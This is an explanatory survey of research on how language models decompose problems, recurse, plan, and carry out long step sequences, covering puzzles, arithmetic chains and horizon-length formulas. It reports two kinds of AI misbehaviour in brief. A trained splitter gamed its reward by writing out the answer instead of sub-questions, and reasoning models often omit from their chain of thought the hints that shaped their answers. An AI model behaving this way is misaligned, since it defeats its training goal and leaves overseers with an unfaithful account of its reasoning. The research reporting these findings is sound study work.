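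Eight programs without sub-calls did better than one program with them in five of the six cases. Running eight programs takes far more computation than running one, though Alizadeh and colleagues describe the comparison as fair because the eight run at the same time, so the user doesn't wait much longer. When the wrapper chose among eight programs in both conditions, sub-calls improved the score in four of the six cases.

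Much of the benefit attributed to recursion therefore comes from letting the model handle the text through code, but the finding doesn't show that self-reflection can replace sub-calls. Alizadeh and colleagues also left out OOLONG-Pairs, where Zhang and colleagues had found the clearest benefit from greater depth. Despite its name, self-reflection only selects an answer, so it can't repair any of the eight programs if all of them are wrong.

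### What recursion adds in theory

A different argument for recursion is that it lets a model do long computations in a short context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a simple system in which a model can call itself on a sub-problem in a fresh context. When the call ends, the system returns only the answer to the calling context and discards the rest of the working.

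Suppose that no single context can be longer than S tokens, and that S is at least the length of the input. Leaving out constant factors, Yang and colleagues compare three ways of working:

- *One chain of thought.* The model can solve any problem that takes up to S steps of computation, but none that needs much more than S² steps.
- *Summaries, or calls nested to a fixed depth.* The model can solve any problem that needs up to S units of memory, even if it takes many more than S steps. No method that keeps all its work in a single context can do better than this.
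- *Calls nested to any depth.* The model can solve any problem that takes up to 2^S steps, however much memory an ordinary program would need for it.

Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that unlimited depth makes more problems solvable than a fixed depth does. Yang and colleagues also prove that a more complicated wrapper with the same limit on each context can't make any more problems solvable.

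Deep recursion saves space. Suppose a simple computer stores symbols in a row of numbered cells, and the model has to work out what is in cell 40 after a billion steps. That depends on what was in and around the cell one step earlier, so the model can call itself to find out, and those calls lead to others about the step before. A chain of thought would have to record a billion steps, but each context in the recursion needs to hold only the input, a step number of at most ten digits, a cell number and a few answers.

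Saving context this way takes a lot of time and storage. The wrapper has to store every unfinished call, and there may be as many of these as there are steps in the computation. Unless the wrapper also saves the answers, the model may have to work out the same ones many times.

The theorem shows that a suitable split exists for every problem a computer can solve, but not that a model could find the split or carry it out without mistakes. It also doesn't explain the results on OOLONG-Pairs, because recursion there was limited to a fixed depth of three levels. Nor does it cover prompts longer than the context, which recursive language models can handle.

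Yang and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks to search for forced wins in Go on a 4 × 4 board. The networks had the same design and learned from the same searches. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the recursive network, which could call itself, reproduced 38.5% of the searches exactly, compared with 1.0% for the network that used chain of thought and 5.6% for one that erased old reasoning and kept summaries.

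On positions like those in training, all three networks gave the right result more than 96% of the time, even though two of them got over a quarter of the searches wrong. A correct answer was therefore poor evidence that a network had searched correctly.

### Why isolation can help a model learn

In a follow-up paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why recursion helps with longer problems. They set aside the savings in context and asked whether hiding everything except the current sub-problem changes what a model learns. They trained two small networks of the same design to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One network saw the whole text of each solution, as in a chain of thought, while the other saw only the sub-problem it was working on.

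On problems like those in training, the isolated network needed fewer examples to do well, but the chain-of-thought network caught up once it had enough. Their performance differed on problems whose solutions were longer than any in training.

| Length compared with the training limit | Chain of thought | Isolated sub-problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
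| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Guessing a single digit would be right about 10% of the time, so the chain-of-thought network soon lost nearly all its ability. The isolated network did well because a long problem consists mostly of the same small sub-problems as a short one. It did worse on the longest problems, where some sub-problems were longer than any in training.

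Yang, Li and colleagues say the difference arises because learning tends to favour the simplest rule that fits the examples. A network that sees the whole text can represent the correct rule with little extra complexity. But it can find a simpler rule that relies on something outside the sub-problem, and that rule may fail on new problems. They prove that if such a rule is simpler than every rule based on the sub-problem alone, a network that learns it must sometimes answer the same sub-problem differently when the surrounding text changes.

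To test this, the researchers planted false clues in the training data. In one version, the result of an early sub-problem always matched the final answer, so the network could copy it instead of doing the calculation. When they broke this link, the chain-of-thought network got 7.0% of the answers right and copied the clue 92.7% of the time. The isolated network, which could not see the clue, got 87.3% right. Five other kinds of clue gave similar results.

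The researchers chose clues that the isolated network couldn't see, so the experiment shows how a chain of thought can go wrong but doesn't measure how often this happens in large models. Both networks also learned from solutions that were already divided correctly, so neither had to plan.

Isolating sub-problems helped here because it hid misleading text from the model. Answering sub-questions separately helped for the same reason in a 2023 result, where it protected a model from a user's wrong suggestion. Isolation has no downside in this arithmetic because nothing outside a sub-problem affects its answer. The objection to factored cognition is about problems where the surrounding text does matter, which these experiments don't test.

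## Do models find good sub-questions by themselves?

In many of the experiments so far, people designed or checked the sub-questions, so these experiments tested execution more than planning. To study planning more directly, researchers have used separate models to split problems and to solve them. They have also studied how models choose their steps when nobody supplies a plan.

### Teaching the two halves separately

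In *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2023) trained pairs of small GPT-2 models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. One model in each pair learned to write sub-questions like GPT-3's, and the other learned to answer them. This is a form of distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The largest pair solved 17.9% of the test problems, while a single model trained to do both solved 13.3%. With GPT-3's sub-questions instead of its own, the pair solved 21.1%.

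The small model that splits problems into sub-questions often produced too many or too few. Its number of sub-questions matched GPT-3's for only 42% of problems. This rose to 80% when the model also received the equations from the solution, but writing those equations already involves much of the planning.

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked whether it is easier to teach a smaller model to break a problem into sub-questions or to solve it. Their teacher was GPT-3.5 and their main student was Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model. They tested different pairings of decomposer and solver on GSM8K and on DROP, a set of questions about short passages.

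| Splitter | Solver | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to solve | 49.0 | 13.4 |

After training, the splitter matched its teacher, but the solver stayed far behind. The contrast is clearest on DROP, where training closed nearly all of the gap between the splitter and the teacher but made the solver worse. On GSM8K, the untrained splitter was only about 2 points behind the teacher, so it had little to learn. The solver gained 21 points there but had started much lower.

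Wu and colleagues suggest that solving a question requires more knowledge than breaking it into sub-questions. Anyone who understands "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" can see that it calls for comparing two ages, but answering it requires knowing them. This can't be the whole explanation, because DROP's passages supply most of the facts needed. Wu and colleagues also noticed that trained solvers sometimes gave the answer to a sub-question as their final answer.

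Splitting also transferred better to new tasks than solving did. With a splitter trained on DROP, GPT-3.5 got 63.2% on GSM8K, whereas a solver trained on DROP got 11.3%. But the untrained splitter had done about as well, so training on DROP didn't hurt performance on GSM8K but didn't help much either. Learning to split also made Vicuna worse at solving problems itself. When Wu and colleagues used the trained splitter as a solver, it got 6.0% on GSM8K, compared with 28.4% for the untrained model.

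A student model that copies good splits doesn't have to discover them. Wu and colleagues compare copying to learning a physics theorem in class, which is much easier than finding it from observations. Very small models struggle even to copy. In Tarasov and Shridhar (2024), *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, sub-questions from the best GPT-2 model led to correct answers 31.9% of the time, averaged over four solvers, compared with 42.9% for ChatGPT's sub-questions.

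However, ChatGPT was a poor judge of its own sub-questions. Tarasov and Shridhar asked it three times whether each one was useful, and it answered yes every time for about 90% of them. The final answer was right 72% of the time when ChatGPT approved all the sub-questions for a problem, and still right 62% of the time when it rejected at least one.

### Learning from final answers

Reasoning models can learn to plan without seeing examples of good splits, because their developers mostly reward them for correct final answers. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common method. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Each attempt then receives a score called its advantage:

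advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The right attempts then get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If the right attempts more often included a check or a useful sub-goal, the model becomes more likely to write one, although nobody rewarded that step directly.

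In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training in two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

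Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. To see whether this mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on worked examples of these behaviours. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples that contained only filler of the same length did not help. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened behaviours the models already had, since it can only reward behaviour that appears in successful attempts.

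The results for sub-goals were less encouraging. When the worked examples combined checking and backtracking with setting sub-goals and working backwards from the target, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened sub-goal setting and working backwards. Sub-goal setting persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking. Countdown may favour trial and error, because a player has few numbers to combine and can easily check each guess.

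A model can also write out fewer checks without checking less. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high and instead tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

### Backtracking and correct answers

Backtracking is now routine in reasoning models. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) analysed 480 responses to problems from the AIME mathematics competition and reports backtracking in every one.

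But more backtracking does not mean better reasoning. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 60 AIME problems. Incorrect attempts contained more revisions than correct ones, even at the same relative point in the reasoning, and had more late bursts of revision. Eleven other combinations of model and problem set showed the same pattern. The revisions may not have caused the failures, since a model may revise more when it can't find a good approach.

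In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a model trained on written examples rather than rewards learned to write long answers before it could reliably use the extra length. After 20 training steps, its answers to programming problems were 19 times as long as before, and its accuracy had fallen from 37.5% to 14.8%. Words such as "verify" and "double-check" were nearly six times as frequent in its correct answers as in its incorrect ones.

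### Rewarding useful sub-questions

If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Chen and colleagues used sub-questions to help a model find its first correct solutions to hard problems.

1. A splitter writes sub-questions for a problem, and another model makes several attempts with these in its prompt. The splitter earns a reward if at least one attempt succeeds and the sub-questions are in the required format.
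2. The trained splitter writes sub-questions for all the training problems.
3. The solver trains on the original problems. If it mostly fails on one, it tries again with the sub-questions. It then learns to write the correct solutions it found this way without seeing the sub-questions.

The splitter and the main solver both started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training made the splitter's sub-questions more useful. Across four collections of mathematics problems, a model solved 34.2% of the problems in at least one of several attempts when given the untrained splitter's sub-questions, and 38.2% when given the trained splitter's.

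The solver also improved. Its average accuracy on eight collections was 20.9% before training, 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.5% after Chen and colleagues' method. Ordinary reinforcement learning with twice as many attempts per problem reached only 23.2%, so the extra attempts don't explain the gain. A small Llama model benefited less, reaching 15.2% instead of 14.0%.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues included sub-questions in every prompt a solver received, during both training and testing. This solver was ahead for the first 100 training steps, then fell behind the one that used sub-questions only on hard problems. The researchers conclude that it had come to rely on the sub-questions and explored less on its own.

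The splitter usually wrote only two sub-questions, and they could be very general. In one problem, 28 students in a class of 50 joined a mathematics club, 21 joined a science club and 6 joined neither, and the task was to find how many joined both. The splitter's sub-questions were how set theory might apply and how to turn the conditions into equations. These suggest a method, but a separate call could not answer them without seeing the problem.

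When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the splitter for success on a single attempt and dropped the format requirement, it wrote out the full solution to the student problem, including the answer, 5. A reward for helping the solver can therefore teach a splitter to solve the problem instead of splitting it.

### Choosing one step at a time

A model that chooses its sub-goals as it goes can still plan badly if it picks whichever step looks best at the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* with questions whose answers lay several links away in a graph of facts. The model started from something named in the question and repeatedly chose a link to follow, such as the one from a book to its author. Every graph contained a path to the right answer, so missing information could not cause a failure.

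The researchers compared four ways of choosing links.

- *Single step* follows the link with the best immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight best partial paths, but still ranks them by the immediate scores of their links.
- *Lookahead* follows each option for two steps before choosing.
- *FLARE*, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 paths of up to three steps and has a language model judge each path as a whole. It uses these judgements to revise its view of the first link, follows one link, and then plans again.

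They also looked for traps, which are first steps that score well immediately but make the answer unreachable or much further away. The table averages results over three collections of questions.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
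| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

Looking ahead kept runs on a correct path for longer and made recovery more likely. The first step mattered most. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct step, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

The trap and recovery rates probably come from a harder subset of the questions. If they applied to every question, the single-step method could have got at most about 47% right, but its overall accuracy was 71.5%.

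Keeping more paths may not help. Suppose nine links look promising but don't lead to the answer, while a tenth looks poor but does. Beam search keeps the eight most promising links, so it discards the right one immediately. Looking one step further would reveal the mistake, but any fixed amount of lookahead can fail if the right path starts to look promising only after that point.

Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. They treat reasoning as choosing each step by its immediate score, but a model can also write out the likely consequences of a step before taking it. Their graph tests used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, none of which were reasoning models.

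Results on simulated household tasks suggest that training can provide much of the benefit of FLARE's search. An agent that chose one action at a time succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without the search.

### Deciding whether to think

A model also has to decide whether a problem needs deliberation. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of getting this wrong. A model can overthink an easy problem, writing redundant reasoning that doesn't make it more accurate, or underthink a hard one by stopping too soon or reasoning in disconnected fragments.

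Their method trains one model both to choose whether to reason and to adjust how much it writes. An earlier version of the model first attempts each training problem several times, which gives a success rate and an average length. During training, a correct answer without explicit reasoning earns a full efficiency bonus. A correct answer with reasoning earns this fraction of it:

exp(−α × T / τ),

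where T is the number of tokens in the answer, τ is the average length of the earlier attempts, and α is 0.9 times their success rate.

For an answer of average length, the model keeps about 41% of its bonus if the earlier model always solved the problem, and about 91% if the earlier model solved it only 10% of the time. Long reasoning therefore reduces the bonus much more on easy problems.

The table compares models on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the much harder AIME 2024. Accuracy is the share of problems solved in at least one of three attempts.

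| Model | GSM-Plus | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 84.3% | 360 | 22.7% | 1,057 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, the starting model | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| AdaptThink, trained to choose whether to reason | 83.6% | 716 | 44.7% | 5,806 |
| DeepScaleR, ordinary reinforcement learning | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |
| When2Think | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |

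Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct's results show why the choice matters. On the school problems, it did almost as well as When2Think while using about a third as many tokens, but it did far worse on AIME.

When2Think improved on its starting model, but DeepScaleR, which was trained on the same collection of problems, did about as well on AIME with shorter outputs. Much of When2Think's improvement in accuracy may therefore have come from reinforcement learning in general. Its clearest advantage over DeepScaleR was on GSM-Plus, where it used about a fifth fewer tokens.

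### Turning slow answers into fast ones

Developers can also try distillation, which trains a model to produce directly what it previously had to work out. In 2023, Shridhar and colleagues tried something close to this by training a GPT-2 model to produce the steps of a solution without sub-questions. It solved 8.2% of GSM8K problems, less than half as many as the pair with a separate splitter. But training on ordinary worked solutions had reached 14.1%, so the low score may be due to this particular way of removing the sub-questions.

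Chen and colleagues had more success when they gave a solver sub-questions as hints, then trained it to reproduce its solutions without them. Its accuracy averaged 35.4% across four collections of problems, compared with 31.0% when the sub-questions stayed in the training prompts. The solver had learned to work without the hints, but it still wrote out its reasoning steps.

### Wrappers or training?

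In 2023, AI researchers and enthusiasts debated whether programs built around language models could supply the deliberate reasoning that the models lacked. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a forum post from that year, described GPT-4 as a better-than-human System 1 and argued that programs such as AutoGPT could add System 2. AutoGPT used the model to split a user's goal into sub-goals, pursue one, judge whether it had succeeded, and try again or move on. It often got stuck in loops, but the post suggested simple fixes, such as asking the model whether its recent steps seemed repetitive. The post also argued that such systems would be easier to oversee because they summarised their work in English.

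By 2024, wrappers had produced few useful agents. One explanation was that models made too many mistakes to complete a long series of sub-goals. Another was that GPT-4 was not quite capable enough for wrappers, which might work with a better model. Some people who favoured wrappers worried that developers would instead use reinforcement learning to train models to plan, which could remove wrappers' advantage for oversight.

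Models have since learned in training much of what the post expected wrappers to provide. Reasoning models check their work and change course within a chain of thought, and human-checked sub-questions barely helped GPT-5.1. The post had argued that a language model by itself could not recognise an important decision and stop to think about it. When2Think trains a modest version of this ability by teaching a model which problems need more reasoning. The worry about oversight was also partly justified, because reasoning models often don't mention in their chain of thought the hints that influenced their answers.

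Wrappers are still useful, but the model now does more of the planning, as in recursive language models. It does not yet find good splits reliably, since GPT-5.2 did much better in that system when given hints about how to divide the problems. Mistakes also remain a concern, since a model can fail to carry out a correct plan.

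## Can a model carry out a correct plan over many steps?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed on long puzzles even when the prompt included instructions for solving them. Critics blamed the tests. Later experiments helped explain the results by giving models a complete plan and measuring how long they could follow it.

### The puzzle dispute

The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The method is short, but the solution takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8, and 1,023 for 10.

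*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles than matching models that answered without long reasoning, but both fell to zero accuracy on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

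The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with a less familiar puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. This was the most surprising result, because finding a method should take more work than following one.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argues that the tests didn't separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out every move. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full solution to a puzzle with only 12 or 13 disks. Models sometimes stopped partway, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that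 holds three.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. They replied that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with very few valid solutions, so length was not the main difficulty on this type of puzzle.

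Output limits explain less of the Tower of Hanoi results. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before reaching the limits, and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the 8-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255, which is hard to explain as an attempt to save space. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no model reached its 30,000-token limit on the puzzle.

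Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had Gemini solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, asking for only a few moves at a time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more. The stages kept each answer short, but every move had to be right, and the model had to work out at each stage where it was in the solution. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

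The program shows that models can write out the method, which they have probably seen many times in training, but not that they can apply it 255 times without an error. Sinha and colleagues therefore interpret the puzzle results as failures of execution. The models start with the right plan and follow it for many moves before making a mistake.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

The horizon length H is the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. If p is the step accuracy, solving p^H = s gives H = ln(s) / ln(p). The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher.

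| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 |

When p, the accuracy on each step, is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% has this effect, and so does raising it from 99.5% to 99.75%, a gain half as large. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on a test of single steps while the length of task that a model can complete keeps doubling.

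The formula holds only if step accuracy is constant, with independent errors, and the model never corrects a mistake.

The puzzle results conflict with the assumption of constant accuracy. If every move carried the same risk of error, a typical first error around move 40 would suggest an accuracy of about 97.5% per move. A model with that accuracy would solve the 31-move puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with 10 disks, but failed before move 50 with 12 disks. The risk of error per move seems to depend on the puzzle's size, even though the rules for a move are always the same.

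### A task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires little except execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after these two is 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39. The model doesn't need to plan, because the words it receives determine each step, or recall facts from training, because the dictionary contains all the facts it needs.

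The researchers first gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models one word per turn and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, more than half of the runs by even the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained an error. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Its actual result corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95% at most.

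Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, although the task didn't require the extra knowledge they usually have. When tested on parts of the task separately, models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total. They did worst when they also had to look up each number, so the main difficulty seems to be keeping track of a changing result while doing something else.

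### Self-conditioning

The models also became less accurate on individual turns as a run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried forward from earlier turns can't explain the decline.

The two remaining explanations were that the growing context made the task harder and that the model's own mistakes in that context led to more mistakes. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

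Both explanations were partly right. Even with a correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still made them worse. So a larger model can overcome the problem of length, at least over 100 turns, and still be affected by self-conditioning.

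A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a probable continuation. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains solved examples, because the model tends to follow their pattern.

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern because it rewards correct answers. They also suggest that removing the reasoning from earlier turns, as the software does, may help the model handle each new turn afresh. The researchers also found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

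Asking for more thought was less effective. Self-conditioning remained in Gemma models that used an ordinary chain of thought. When the researchers told models to recheck their previous total at every turn, the Gemma models improved at first, but the checks soon filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Models without reasoning improved when the wrapper deleted all but the most recent turns, but this works only if the model doesn't need the deleted text.

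The experiment planted errors in the answers from earlier turns, so it doesn't show how well a reasoning model recovers from a mistake in the chain of thought it is still writing. Shojaee and colleagues found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve a puzzle, it had often settled on a wrong solution early and wasted the rest of its reasoning. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from errors in its earlier answers better than from errors in its current chain of thought.

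Something like self-conditioning may also affect agents. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three tests involving shopping websites, simulated household tasks and general questions. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, such as when an agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. They warn that these judgements are subjective.

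### How many steps fit in one answer?

Reasoning also lets a model do far more steps in a single turn. For each model, Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words it could add up in one answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six. These were the results for four reasoning models in 2025:

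| Model | Steps in one answer, at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

According to the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.99% and Claude's to about 99.95%. This difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length. At the more usual success rate of 50%, GPT-5's horizon under the formula would be about 6,800 steps, assuming its step accuracy stayed the same on longer lists.

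Addition is a fairly easy test of long execution because a network could in principle add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with chains of matrix multiplications, which computer scientists generally believe can't be computed in a fixed number of parallel steps. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped substantially.

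### Less effort for each question

The assumption of constant step accuracy may also fail because a model puts less effort into each part of a longer job. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (October 2026) by putting several unrelated questions in one prompt, so an early mistake couldn't make a later question unanswerable.

For their main test, the researchers used only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked individually. They combined these into groups of up to 20 and scored each answer separately. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it received ten such questions at once. The smaller open-weight models' accuracy fell more. Running out of context can't explain these drops, because most responses used less than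 a quarter of the context available.

To measure effort in the open-weight models, Li and colleagues labelled each question and counted the reasoning tokens that the model spent on it. The share of its usual reasoning that a question received followed a power law:

T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m,

where k is the number of questions in the prompt, T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens spent on one of them, and T(1) is the number spent on the same question by itself. The median value of m was −0.54. With ten questions, each then gets 10^(−0.54), or about 29%, of the reasoning it would get alone. The total still rises, but only to about 2.9 times the amount for one question. The values of m ranged from −0.88 to −0.04, which means that with ten questions the share could be anything from 13% to 91%, depending on the model and the type of question.

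When several questions shared a prompt, the reasoning for each one shrank by about the same proportion. Questions that needed little reasoning were still answered well, but errors became much more likely on those that had needed long reasoning when asked alone. Forcibly shortening the reasoning produced a similar pattern, which supports the idea that reduced reasoning causes the errors. Combining questions did not lower accuracy on two question sets that need little reasoning.

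Li and colleagues also tried random groups of six, this time including questions that the models often got wrong. The table shows some of the results for GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in groups of six | Change in tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | −18.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | −36.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | −67.4% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | −80.5% |

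Opus 5 lost less than one point in this test, against about seven in the main test. The groups of questions were smaller, and they included questions on which it could improve by luck as well as ones on which it could only get worse. It also cut its output much less than the other models did. The seven-point loss shows that Opus 5 can fail on questions it had seemed to master, but a user who puts a few questions in one prompt may not notice much difference.

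The researchers put the sensitive questions in small groups and the others in large ones, which reduced the number of tokens by 43% on average without lowering accuracy. They first had to measure how sensitive each question was. When they instead predicted the sensitivity of new questions, they saved far fewer tokens.

If a model spreads its reasoning over the steps of a plan in the same way, its accuracy on each step will fall as the plan gets longer. This is only a possibility, because Li and colleagues tested separate questions. In the puzzle experiments, total reasoning instead fell as the puzzle grew near the point of collapse. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that this drop is like people giving up when a task overloads them.

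Earlier reasoning may also distract a model. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave models several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy fell in all five open-weight models, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better with four problems. In the models the researchers could examine, the middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while solving the last. (Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text.) Golikov and colleagues conclude that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning. But the models may also have reasoned less about the last problem, as Li and colleagues' results suggest.

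### Is there a limit that more reasoning cannot pass?

Two papers from 2026 argue that long written reasoning must eventually fail because of how language models work. If they are right, better training will not be enough to prevent this.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on puzzles that required putting a row of items in a given order by swapping neighbours. It measured difficulty by the smallest number of swaps that would solve the puzzle. Accuracy fell below 50% at 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50.

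Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate rises with each step, because the model finds it harder to pick out the current state from a growing text. They write the error rate at step d as

ε(d) = ε₀ + c × d,

where ε₀ is the starting error rate and c is how much it grows per step. The chance of completing d steps without error is then at most about

exp(−ε₀ × d − c × d² / 2).

GPT-4o has an estimated starting error rate of 2%, which grows by 0.1 percentage points per step. As a result, its chance of having made no errors falls to 50% after about 22 steps. With a constant 2% error rate, this would take about 34 steps.

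More reasoning did not help much in Guo and colleagues' tests. Encouraging models to write longer reasoning raised accuracy by about one point, and telling them the length of the shortest solution raised it by 4 to 7 points. Training a small Llama model on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length added only 0.9 points on the harder puzzles. Guo and colleagues think these results support the idea that the network's design limits performance.

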